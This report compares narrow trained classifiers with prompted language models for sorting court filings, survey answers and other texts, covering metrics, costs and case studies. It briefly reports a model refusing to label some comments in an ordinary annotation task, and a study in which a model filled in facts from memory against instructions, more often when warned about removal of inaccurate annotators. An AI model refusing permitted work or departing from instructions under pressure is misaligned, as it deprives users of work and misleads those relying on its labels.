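# Replacing narrow classifiers with general-purpose language models in courts, agencies and companies

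## What is being replaced, and what replaces it?

Courts, government agencies and companies have to sort large volumes of text. For example, a court registry separates appeals from judgments, and a social network decides which posts break its rules. These organizations have done much of this work with narrow classifiers, which can only assign inputs to the fixed set of categories they were trained on. Since about 2023, some have used general-purpose language models instead. Developers train these models on large amounts of text, and one model can then follow written instructions to do many tasks, including sorting.

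A narrow classifier and a general-purpose language model both take in a document and return a category. Following one document through each shows where they differ.

### One filing through a classifier

Brazil's Supreme Court estimated that its staff would need 22,000 hours to analyse the roughly 42,000 cases it received every six months, or about half an hour per case. In *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court*, Braz, Silva and colleagues (2018) built a classifier for the first step, identifying the type of document in each file. It uses six categories: appellate decisions, extraordinary appeals (which raise constitutional questions), requests to review the refusal of such an appeal, administrative orders, judgments, and "Others".

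Take an extraordinary appeal that arrives as a scanned PDF. Software first converts the image to text. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 tokens (words or word-like units), about a page, because the first page is usually the most informative and later pages in a file may belong to some other document. It turns each token into a list of 100 numbers and runs the sequence through a neural network both forwards and backwards. The network ends in six outputs, one per category, and a function called softmax converts the six raw values z into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

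score for category k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_6)]

Suppose the filing scores 0.72 as an extraordinary appeal, 0.19 as a review request and 0.09 across the other four categories (invented numbers). The category with the highest score becomes the filing's label. The court can also set a threshold, the score above which the output leads to action. With a threshold of 0.90, this filing goes to a clerk, while one that scores 0.95 goes straight to the appeals team. The court can change how much work stays with people by moving the threshold, without changing the model.

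The classifier learned to recognise extraordinary appeals from labelled examples and contains no stated definition of one. Four specialist lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand. Training made 20 passes through 70% of those documents, adjusting the network's internal values to bring its outputs closer to the lawyers' labels. This took two minutes on one graphics card. The lawyers' labels on the remaining documents serve as reference labels, which are labels from qualified people against which a tool is scored. Braz and colleagues kept 20% of the documents for checks during development and 10%, or 682 documents, for the final test.

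### The same filing through a language model

Now suppose the court gave the filing to a language model. Someone would write a prompt, which is all the text given to the model, instead of training a model for the task. The prompt would contain a sentence setting the task, the six categories with a line of description each, a request to answer with one category name, and the filing. The model receives this as one continuous text and produces its answer token by token, even when the answer is a single label, as Valdes Gonzalez (2026) notes in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. Ordinary software then has to extract the category name from the answer.

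*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool of this kind at Softplan, a Brazilian company whose platform processes court case files. The tool's prompt defines 28 types of filing. The tool left 87% of about 840,000 documents as unknown, mostly certificates, notices and other papers that fall outside the 28 types.

A trained classifier gives a probability for every category, so users can apply a threshold. According to Valdes Gonzalez, language models rented over the internet typically return only the label, or a likelihood figure that users cannot compare across versions or suppliers. Google Cloud's comparison of its old classifier service with its language model Gemini lists confidence scores as supported only by the classifier service.

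A user can ask the model to write a number beside its label, but that number is also generated text. Antunes and colleagues object that it is not a calibrated probability. If it were, about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 would be right. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, a migration guide from Amazon's cloud business, includes a sample prompt for finding financial events. The prompt instructs the model to give each event's trigger word a score between 0.95 and 0.999, so a threshold of 0.90 would accept all of those answers.

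### Counting the errors

An evaluator can score either tool the same way. In a hypothetical example, a registry runs 1,000 filings through a tool that only has to flag extraordinary appeals, and lawyers then label every filing.

| | Extraordinary appeal | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Recall is the share of cases that should be flagged that the tool flags, here 80 / 120, or 67%. Evaluators often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 73% here. Lawyers who search documents for a lawsuit also use elusion, the share of documents marked irrelevant that are relevant. If the appeals are the relevant documents, elusion is 40 / 900, or 4.4%.

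The tool's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 filings it got right, is 94%, even though it missed a third of the appeals. A tool that flagged nothing would still have 88% accuracy, because appeals are rare.

Lowering the threshold makes the tool miss fewer appeals but wrongly flag more filings. It might then flag 160 filings, 108 of them real appeals, which would raise recall to 90% and lower precision to 67.5%. Which setting is better is a matter of judgment, because it depends on whether a missed appeal is worse for the court than a clerk's wasted minutes.

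Averages can also hide a weak category. The Brazilian classifier had an average F1 of 84% and reached 93% on judgments, but only 73 of the 103 test documents it labelled as appellate decisions really were. Of the 30 mistakes, 25 were miscellaneous papers from "Others". A registry that acted on that label alone would have misrouted more than a quarter of those documents.

Validation is testing that shows a tool is fit for a stated use on stated inputs, and it relies on scores like these. (Engineers also use "validation set" more narrowly, for the portion of data used in development.) The 84% applies to six categories, one court's scans and one trained network. A language model's score also depends on its prompt and on which version of the model the supplier was running at the time of the test.

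### Why institutions change tools

Labelled examples are the main expense of a narrow classifier, and a language model can be used without them. *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) gives the scarcity and cost of expert labels as a reason to prompt a model instead of training one. Prompting can work well on easy tasks. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), seven language models sorted Ukrainian court documents by case type without examples, and the best two got 270 of 273 right. Adding examples to the prompt made four of the seven less accurate.

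The saving applies to training, though. Measuring those results still required 273 documents with trustworthy labels. An institution that skips labelling altogether gets a working tool but doesn't know its precision or recall.

Language models are also attractive because they can be revised quickly. When a category changes, the owner of a language model can edit the prompt instead of relabelling examples and retraining a classifier. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) says this cuts the time needed to change rules about what users may post "from months to hours". Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples, which the model then labels without seeing their answers. The experts review the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, rewrite any ambiguous wording and run the set again. OpenAI was describing its own product and published no measurements to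 support the figure, but it is clear why this method would be faster. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier takes longer to update because it "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples, whereas the newer model takes the policy and the content together. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform that model.

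That model returns its reasoning with each label, whereas a softmax classifier returns only a score. An official who must justify a decision will find a paragraph of reasons more useful than "0.72". But the tests that OpenAI reported in that announcement cover only the labels, not whether the stated reasoning is what actually produced them.

Language models can also simplify procurement, because one contract can cover sorting, summarising and drafting, where an institution might otherwise buy or build a tool for each. Google Cloud advertises a single model and format across tasks, at prices generally lower than those of its old text classifier. Valdes Gonzalez found the opposite on four standard English test sets, where trained classifiers cost roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much as prompting and had similarly shorter delays. Google's baseline is its own hosted service, while Valdes Gonzalez's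 is openly available models that an institution can run itself. A customer switching from a hosted classifier may well save money, but an agency with its own small model would probably pay more.

Sometimes the institution has no choice, because the supplier withdraws the old product. Google Cloud stopped customers from training or updating classifiers on its AutoML Text service in September 2024, shut the service down in June 2025 and pointed them to Gemini. Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the end date for LUIS, which sorted users' requests by intent, and offered a successor with a language-model option that customers can deploy "with no training". On 30 April 2026 Amazon closed three features of its text-analysis service Comprehend, but only to new customers, and suggested language-model prompts in place of two of those features. Perspective API, which many publishers use to score abusive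 comments, goes out of service after 31 December 2026. None of these changes depended on a customer finding that the old tool was failing, or that the new one was better on the customer's own documents.

### Four starting points

People describe very different changes as "replacing the old system with AI". The comparisons anyone can make depend on what was in place before, and published cases have one of four starting points.

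A trained classifier, like the Brazilian one, allows the clearest comparison with a language model. It comes with categories, recorded test scores and usually a set of labelled documents, so an evaluator can run both tools on the same files. Microsoft describes building one as labelling data, training, evaluating and improving before release, and each step can leave records.

A scripted system follows paths that programmers set in advance. It might be a web form that routes a filing according to which box the lawyer ticked, or a chatbot with a menu and prewritten replies. Such a system does not interpret free text. A language model that replaces it takes on that task, so there may be no earlier error rate to compare with the new one.

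A keyword list flags any document that contains certain words. In the court's case, the phrase "extraordinary appeal" would flag the appeals themselves and every judgment that mentions one. *What we'll do*, the opening chapter of an online course that teaches journalists to classify text with language models, calls such methods "brittle and error-prone". They are also completely predictable, which is useful in an audit. Adopting a language model doesn't always eliminate keyword lists. Amazon's sample prompt for financial events includes a list of permitted trigger words, such as "acquired" and "bankruptcy".

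The last starting point is human review, where the old error rate is easiest to forget. *AI Appeals Processor* (2026) reports on a government agency whose staff sorted citizens' appeals by hand. They took 15 to 30 minutes per appeal and chose the right category 67% of the time. The agency brought in a trained classifier, not a language model, and kept its staff as reviewers, whose corrections became labels for later retraining. Most of the remaining errors came from categories that overlap by statutory definition, a problem that changing the tool does not fix. Compared with a human baseline of 67%, a new tool can look impressive and still misplace many appeals.

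Real cases mix these. OpenAI's account of content moderation, for instance, starts from human moderators supported by smaller trained models.

### Where the line runs

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task, can turn a language model into a narrow classifier that returns one of six labels and nothing else. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, would still count such a model as general-purpose because of how developers built it.

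Softplan still uses its language model to sort filings, but it has made a first attempt at training a classifier for the job. Antunes and colleagues took 50 minutes on one processor to train a much smaller model on 32,000 of the language model's labels. On 9,092 held-out documents, the small model agreed with the language model 91.2% of the time. A far simpler baseline using weighted word counts agreed 90.2% of the time, and the small model's advantage was mainly in rare types of filing. These figures measure agreement with the language model, so they don't account for mistakes that both models share. The small model also takes written descriptions of its categories, as a prompted model does, and is designed so that an office can change its organisation chart without retraining the model.

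Other institutions use classifiers and language models together. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology, and passes only that content to a language model for closer review.

Whether an institution has a narrow classifier or a general-purpose tool therefore depends on what its staff can ask the software to do, as well as on the technology. If a registry's software can return only the 28 filing types, and nobody at the registry can set it another task by typing a new instruction, it is a narrow classifier, even if it was a general-purpose model before fine-tuning. If the staff can write their own prompts to the same underlying model, they have a general-purpose tool, even if they use it only to sort filings.

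## Does the language model do the old job better?

When categories are fixed and labelled examples are plentiful, a trained classifier usually matches or beats a prompted language model and costs far less to run. The February 2026 comparison by Valdes Gonzalez measured both accuracy and cost. The trained classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, small, openly available models fine-tuned separately for each dataset. The language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the texts from a prompt, once with instructions alone and once with a few worked examples.

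The table shows the best-scoring model on each side. The F1 scores are averages over the categories (macro-F1), so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Test set | Tool | Training labels | F1 | Cost per million texts | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 categories | RoBERTa | 25,000 | 94.8% | $33 | 0.62 s |
| | Claude, with examples | none | 96.5% | $2,120 | 1.31 s |
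| Short phrases from reviews, 2 categories | BERT | 47,144 | 94.4% | $8 | 0.15 s |
| | Claude, with examples | none | 94.4% | $600 | 1.11 s |
| News topics, 4 categories | RoBERTa | 120,000 | 94.6% | $10 | 0.19 s |
| | Claude, instructions only | none | 91.4% | $441 | 1.43 s |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | DistilBERT | 560,000 | 99.4% | $7 | 0.13 s |
| | Claude, instructions only | none | 98.8% | $752 | 1.13 s |

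Claude cost between 44 and 107 times as much as the classifier it was compared with, and scored higher only on film reviews, by less than two points. GPT-4o was cheaper than Claude but scored lower on all four sets. The measured delays differ by a factor of 14 at most, so the classifiers' advantage in speed is smaller than their advantage in cost, and smaller than a reader would expect from the study's summary. On the film reviews, which are long, GPT-4o answered in 0.34 seconds, faster than both BERT and RoBERTa.

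These conditions favor trained classifiers. Few institutions have 25,000 reliable labels for a task, let alone 560,000, and the cost figures don't include obtaining them. Both language models are also now well behind the newest ones.

### Results on newer models

In October 2026, Rafe and Das ran a similar comparison with more recent models in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. Their strongest trained classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, has under half a billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The prompted language models included Google's Gemma-4-31B, an open model with about 31 billion parameters.

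They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes how such a tool works. The user sends a text and a list of options with each request, and the tool returns a probability for every option but no written answer. Its output is like a classifier's, but it can take on new categories without training, as a prompted language model can.

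| Task | DeBERTa, trained on the task | Gemma-4-31B, prompted | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to a virtual assistant, 150 categories | 95.3% | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| Online-banking queries, 77 categories | 95.0% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments, 6 categories | 75.6% | 57.3% | 60.4% |
| Politeness of a request, 3 categories | 72.9% | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| Will a discussion turn into a personal attack? | 59.2% | 58.8% | 55.8% |
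| Does a participant hold a position of power? | 58.6% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The figures are accuracies. The gap between DeBERTa and Gemma could be due to chance on the virtual-assistant requests, but it is 13 points on the banking queries. The assistant's categories cover ten subjects, while the banking categories are similar and all concern a single service, which probably makes a bank's own labelled examples more valuable. No tool did well on the last two tasks, so an institution would have little reason to automate either.

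When there are no labeled examples to train on, the order reverses and the language model is more accurate. Rafe and Das also tested an older kind of classifier that needs no task-specific training and compares each text with a description of every category. It got 50.7% of the virtual-assistant requests right, compared with 94.2% for Gemma.

A trained classifier's lead comes partly from learning how a particular set of labels was produced. On social media posts whose emotion labels came from their hashtags, DeBERTa scored 93.8% and Gemma 47.4%. Two small decision models with that collection in their training data scored about 80%. On the Reddit comments, where human raters had agreed on the emotion, those two models did no better than Jev. A classifier that learns this way is useful to an institution that wants its existing labelling practice reproduced, but it will reproduce a poor practice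 too.

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, tested commercial models on 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims. The models had to say whether each comment repeated the claim, corrected it or did neither. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an F1 of 62%, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best prompted model. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42% with the same general-purpose category names, partly because it refused to label some comments. RoBERTa needed fewer than 900 labels to outperform the prompted models, but the labels came from one annotator, who chose from comments that ChatGPT had preselected.

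Other 2026 comparisons had similar results. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested models on classifying why scientific papers cite each other. Fine-tuned classifiers beat the best prompt on both datasets, by eight to nine points on one of them. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), small fine-tuned models outscored commercial models, including Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, on a political-science task. Most of these tests used small, cheap or mid-sized language models, so they are weak evidence about the most capable commercial ones.

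### Industry and job codes

National statistics offices turn survey answers such as "I fix lifts" into official codes for industries and occupations. There are hundreds of codes, and the answers are short and often vague.

*ClassifAI*, by the Data Science Campus of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes a pilot at the ONS, which already uses a mix of lookup tables, trained classifiers and clerical staff. In the pilot tool, a small model first converts the survey answer into numbers and compares it with descriptions of the industry codes to produce a shortlist. Google's Gemini-Pro then picks a code from the shortlist, or returns "uncodable" with a question for the respondent.

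ONS Data Science Campus compared the language-model tool with a logistic regression, a simple kind of trained classifier, on thousands of answers from October 2023 to March 2024 that clerical staff had coded. The language model agreed with the staff more often on both broad two-digit codes and detailed five-digit ones, but the team calls the improvement "marginal" and gives no figures. The team also found the language model better at interpreting technical jargon, and suggests using it on difficult answers for which a conventional classifier gives a low score.

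This is one of the few cases in which an institution compared a language model, a trained classifier and its own staff on the same documents, but it doesn't settle much. Without figures, nobody can tell whether the improvement would justify the extra cost, and the classifier was a logistic regression, which is easier to beat than the fine-tuned models in the tests above. The score also measures agreement with clerical coders, so it can't show where the model was right and the staff were wrong. The office released the code for research and warned against using it in production without further assessment.

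The International Growth Centre, which worked with Zambia's national statistics agency, reports in *Artificial intelligence in national statistics* on a test that compared a language model with people. Enumerators, who interview households for the labour force survey, are supposed to assign four-digit codes from two codebooks of more than 300 pages each. Officials at the agency's headquarters coded 1,059 answers to provide reference labels, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo coded the same answers from the job title, job description and main activities.

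Each further digit narrows the category, and a match on one digit requires a match on all those before it. On industry codes, GPT-4 Turbo beat the enumerators by seven to eight percentage points on every digit. On occupation codes, it led by nearly seven points on the first digit, was about even on the second, and trailed by 12 points on the third and 21 on the fourth. The change would have helped a ministry that needs only broad occupational groups and hurt one that needs detailed occupations.

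IGC attributes the weak result on detailed occupations to a lack of country and interview context. Another possible explanation is that the prompt contained neither codebook, so the model had to recall the code numbers. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job adverts, found that six leading models got 80–100% of job titles wrong when asked for official occupation codes from memory. Reliance on memory can't fully explain the weak result, since GPT-4 Turbo also worked from memory on the industry codes and did well. But a shortlist like the one in the UK pilot removes the need to recall codes, and the IGC team plans to add the codebooks and try newer models.

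Shortlists are also useful where no training data exist. As *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, some occupational classifications have no public collection of expert-coded answers, only an index of job titles and codes. Without those answers to train a conventional classifier, an outside team can still search the index and ask a language model to choose among the results.

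### Court documents and regional decrees

In the undergraduate thesis *Arquiteturas híbridas explicáveis com modelos lineares e LLMs*, Bertho (2025) revisited the six document types at Brazil's Supreme Court. The thesis compared a conventional linear classifier, which weighs words and short phrases by how distinctive they are, with two versions of Google's Gemma 3 that have 270 million and 4 billion parameters.

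| Tool | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 98.3% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 98.4% | 82.4% |

The three perform almost equally well. Bertho attributes this to the formulaic language of court documents, since a judgment contains phrases that an appeal does not, and a word-counting method can find them. However, both Gemma models had been fine-tuned on the court's labels and could return only the six categories, so they were narrow classifiers themselves. The thesis is good evidence that a bigger model adds little to this task once labels exist, but it doesn't show how a prompted model would do.

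The regional government of Emilia-Romagna in Italy had a large archive of unlabelled administrative acts and funded a doctoral project to find an affordable way to sort them into 19 subjects. In *Scarce Data and Complex Texts*, Palmieri (2026) prompted three language models to do this and tested them on 264 hand-labelled acts. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 67%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 44% and the small Llama 3 8B 15%.

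GPT-4o then labelled another 1,405 acts, and Palmieri trained two simple classifiers on the results. The better one scored 55%, below GPT-4o but above the two free models. Training and testing it took minutes on an ordinary computer, while Llama had needed a whole day for the 264 test acts. GPT-4o's 67% is probably slightly too high, because the project picked the best of several prompts using the same 264 acts. The classifiers were trained on GPT-4o's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so they may do worse than classifiers trained on human labels.

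### How many labels are enough?

An institution with fewer than 25,000 labels may still do better with a trained classifier, depending on the task. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, trained DeBERTa on growing numbers of labeled examples until it overtook Jev, which used none. DeBERTa needed 100 to 250 examples on hate speech and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of assistant requests. On another set of requests, the 150-category one that Rafe and Das also used, it never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data.

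The tasks differed, so that last result doesn't necessarily conflict with DeBERTa's four-point lead over Jev in the table above. Iqbal and colleagues offered the tools only 3 to 22 related options for each text, always including the right one, whereas Rafe and Das offered all 150. Long lists are harder for an untrained tool. Jev's accuracy on the same requests fell from 99.0% with five options to 91.3% with 150, and Gemma's fell from 99.5% to 94.2%.

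Labelled examples can also improve a prompted tool. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) added the most similar texts from a labelled pool to each request, which raised Jev's accuracy by an average of 7.7 points over three datasets. With 100 labels per category, a local combination of simple models came within about a point of this method, but it did much worse on its weakest category, finding 29.7% of the cases there compared with 42.8% for Jev. But when 30% of the pool had plausible but wrong labels, Jev's accuracy fell by 7 points.

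For data in tables, such as customer records, a model trained on labelled examples usually needs few of them to outperform a small, cheap language model. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared the two approaches on 18 business datasets. In 86% of the comparisons, the trained model did better with no more labels than the dataset already contained. The paper recommends using the language model as a stopgap while an organisation collects its first labels.

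All of this assumes that the categories stay the same. If they change, some of the labels an institution has paid for may no longer fit, whereas a prompted model needs only a new prompt. The evidence is more mixed on changes in how often each category occurs. Iqbal and colleagues simulated such changes and found that Jev's and DeBERTa's probabilities became less reliable to a similar degree. Bodner found on one dataset that the simple local models fell 10.9 points behind Jev after the mix of categories changed.

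Language also affects the result, but mostly for weaker models. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) tested models on spotting certain Turkish verb phrases. Classifiers built on a Turkish model found 67–80% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without examples, found none. Stronger models have performed well in languages other than English, including GPT-4o in Italian and the best prompted models on Ukrainian court documents. An agency has more reason to train its model if it wants to run a small one on its own computers in a language with relatively little text online.

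### Volume and speed

A trained classifier has a large cost at the start and a small one per document. Suppose an institution needs L labels at a price of c each, and that a document costs p with the language model and q with the classifier. The classifier has paid for its labels after N documents:

N = L × c / (p − q)

At the film-review prices, classifying a million texts costs $1,175 using Claude with instructions alone and $33 using RoBERTa. If a training label costs 50 cents (an invented price), RoBERTa saves enough to cover 25,000 labels after about 11 million reviews, or 250 labels after about 109,000. A court that sorted 42,000 documents of that length would pay Claude's supplier about $49, so cost would hardly matter. For a social network with millions of posts a day, cost could decide which model to use.

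Newer tools have changed the price. In a test with two to five options per question, Rafe and Das measured $8 per million decisions for Jev and $22 to $62 for Gemma on a rented processor. Those prices are close to what BERT and its relatives cost in the February study, although the texts and hardware differed. With 150 options, the cost rose to $110 for Jev and $289 for Gemma, because a prompted tool has to process every category description for each decision. A trained classifier doesn't, so its cost advantage grows with the number of categories.

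Some users don't need a language model to read most of their documents. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, the Chinese job-advert study, covers 750 million adverts, each of which the job sites had already filed under one of a few thousand headings. It describes using a capable language model to match each heading to an official code once, then giving every advert under that heading the same code.

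Delay depends heavily on how the institution runs the model. Gemma took a median of 28 seconds to write out its answers to one request, without the usual speed optimisations. When Rafe and Das read its probabilities for the options directly, it took 0.67 seconds and was about as accurate. Jev took 0.14 seconds. Letting a similar model, Qwen3.6-27B, reason before answering raised its accuracy by about two points on three test sets, but cost roughly ten times as much as reading its probabilities. A statistics office that codes its survey overnight can wait for a slower tool, but a bank that routes customers during a chat could use one only for doubtful cases.

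### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a housing agency tests its old classifier and a language model on the same 10,000 letters it has received, 200 of which are from people about to be evicted. These numbers are invented.

| | Letters | Classifier right | Language model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 200 | 170 | 110 |
| Routine | 9,800 | 9,330 | 9,390 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

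Both tools are 95% accurate, but the classifier misses 30 urgent letters and the language model misses 90. The language model also wrongly marks 60 fewer routine letters as urgent. If a missed eviction costs the agency $2,000 in emergency housing and a false alarm costs $5 of a clerk's time, the classifier's errors cost $62,350 and the language model's cost $182,050. The language model could equally be the better tool for urgent letters, and the difference would not be visible in the accuracy figure either.

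High accuracy can hide failures in real tests too. At Brazil's Supreme Court, Bertho also tried a very simple classifier called Naive Bayes. It was 96% accurate, only two points below the other tools, but it put nearly everything in "Others", the largest category, and had an F1 of zero on requests to review the refusal of an appeal. Among the three good tools, the largest Gemma model had the highest accuracy. It was seven to eight points better than the linear classifier on extraordinary appeals but about three points worse on administrative orders.

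In the Reddit test, the prompted models were weakest on comments that repeated the false claim, which Lee and colleagues consider the worst to miss. RoBERTa's F1 on those comments was 52%, while no prompted model with balanced results exceeded 34%. People who correct a claim tend to cite evidence, but people who believe it often show this indirectly or with sarcasm, and the fine-tuned model had been trained on labelled examples of such comments. Bodner describes a two-stage arrangement whose accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the alternative's, but whose precision on toxic messages fell by 7.3 points.

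Scores on rare categories can also mislead when the test contains few examples. In Emilia-Romagna, cutting the boilerplate from the end of each act raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 57% to 67%. One of the 19 subjects, sport and recreation, had only six acts in the test, and GPT-4o went from getting none right to getting all six right. Those six acts account for more than half of the improvement.

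## What new kinds of error appear?

Both narrow classifiers and language models can miss an eviction letter by putting it in the wrong category. Language models also fail in ways that narrow classifiers can't, mainly because they write their answers and have absorbed much outside knowledge. But some failures that people blame on language models long predate them, so a fair comparison has to include how classifiers fail.

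### How narrow classifiers fail

A narrow classifier can only return a category from its list, so it can't invent an answer, but it will also label a document that fits no category. Softmax scores add up to 1 for any input, so if someone gave the classifier at Brazil's Supreme Court a restaurant menu, one of the six scores would still be the highest. The classifier might label the menu "Others", or it might give it a high score as a judgment. A threshold catches such a document only if its highest score is low.

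Classifiers can also learn false cues, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. Training strengthens any pattern that predicts the labels, whatever it means. Suppose most of the appeals in a court's labelled sample came from one office, whose scanner prints a stamp at the top of each page. The classifier could learn to identify appeals by the stamp. It would then do well on test documents from the same sample and badly on appeals from other offices.

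Changes in the incoming documents cause errors too. In the earlier registry example, 120 of every 1,000 filings were appeals and the tool's precision was 80%. Suppose appeals later fall to 30 in every 1,000 and the tool still flags the same share of each type of filing. It will flag 20 appeals and about 22 other filings, so its precision will drop to 48%. A language model would lose precision in the same way. A classifier has an additional problem if a new law creates another kind of appeal, because it will force those appeals into its old categories until someone retrains it.

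Omitting text from a tool's input is not a new problem either. The Brazilian classifier's limit of 1,000 tokens is reasonable for identifying a type of document, but it would be a serious fault in a tool that had to judge the contents of a whole file.

### Answers outside the list

The software that extracts a label from a language model's answer sometimes finds none. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 20 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between August 2025 and May 2026. The models had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a scientific peer review, and which of two daily food logs contained fewer calories. Each question had two permitted answers. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and model settings, and repeated a request once if the answer was unusable.

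Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave too few valid answers to score in any set-up on either task, and so did Gemini 3.5 Flash on all the food logs. This may be because most answers were limited to 512 tokens, which a model that reasons first could use up before giving a label. If so, a higher limit would fix the problem.

An institution needs a rule for handling unusable answers before it starts. If its software silently drops them, its precision and recall will cover only the documents that received a usable label. Some software can prevent unusable answers by restricting the model's output to the listed categories. The model then has to choose a label for every document, as a classifier does, unless the list includes an option such as "cannot determine".

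### Facts from outside the document

Courts and agencies often have to decide a case on what is in the file. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested whether language models rely only on the text when they already have information about a person named in it. In October 2026 they gave three commercial models short invented passages about people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. They asked for the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, and instructed the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine". They also tested the same passages with other names, including names unconnected to anyone well known.

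When a passage contradicted the public figure's real life, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models answered from memory. But when the passage contained no relevant information, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did this with the unconnected names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always correctly answered "cannot determine" to all three questions.

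One passage said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a small vegetable garden. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment and gave the reason that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer". The famous Sheryl Crow is a singer, but the passage doesn't mention this and could be about someone else with the same name.

An ordinary audit that compared the labels with outside records would miss nearly all of these errors, because 354 of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave for the public figures' names were true of the famous person. The direct risk to claimants is small, since few people in case files share a name with a celebrity. Similar errors might occur with well-known companies or earlier court cases, but Wang and Song did not test these.

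Adding one sentence to the prompt could worsen or eliminate the problem. When the prompt warned that the project would remove inaccurate annotators, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupations rose from 17.0% to 25.7%. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised it to 29.3%. A reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure reduced it to zero, as did replacing the name with a placeholder. But the reminder also made the model too cautious about gender, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 77.7% on passages that showed the person's gender through pronouns.

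Irrelevant details also affected ratings. Wang and Song asked the models to score job applicants for leadership from 1 to 10, using profiles that described only hobbies. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average score of 1.08, which rose by 0.28 points when the applicant had a famous name. Adding a sentence saying that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 0.19 points on these profiles and lowered it by 0.25 on detailed ones. These shifts are small, but they could matter for applicants near a cut-off, and an applicant could add such a sentence on purpose.

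A classifier that sorts filings into six types can't make most of these mistakes, because it has no field for a person's occupation. The risk arises when an institution uses a language model to extract facts or rate people as well as sort documents.

### Different answers to the same document

Once trained, a narrow classifier gives the same document the same scores every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. This makes its errors easier to study, because an evaluator who finds one can reproduce it. A language model's answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, chance and the version of the model.

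A language model's output can depend on chance because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.55 and "routine" 0.45 as the label for a letter. At a temperature of 1, it will answer "routine" in 45% of runs. At zero, it will answer "urgent" every time, and the user won't see how close the two probabilities were.

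Even a temperature of zero doesn't quite guarantee identical answers, since rounding differences can decide a near tie. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight language models to re-score student writing from an earlier experiment. It set the temperature to zero and also switched off parallel processing in the software to make its results reproducible. The experiment's estimated effect on science writing was still twice as large with one model (0.22) as with another (0.11).

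Giving a model documents in batches instead of one at a time can also change the labels. Thomas and colleagues used 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed, so every "AI" label was almost certainly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time with a plain prompt, but 13 when it received them in batches of ten. An agency that tested a model on single documents might well batch them later to save money and assume that the measured accuracy still applied.

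Newer models did better on this task. The five most recent, released between mid-April and late May 2026, never labelled more than 2% of the reviews as AI-written in any set-up with valid answers. The food logs are weaker evidence. In the full data, the second day had fewer calories about half the time, and the study counted a false effect whenever a model chose that day in at least 53% of pairs. Many set-ups reached that threshold. But Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached.

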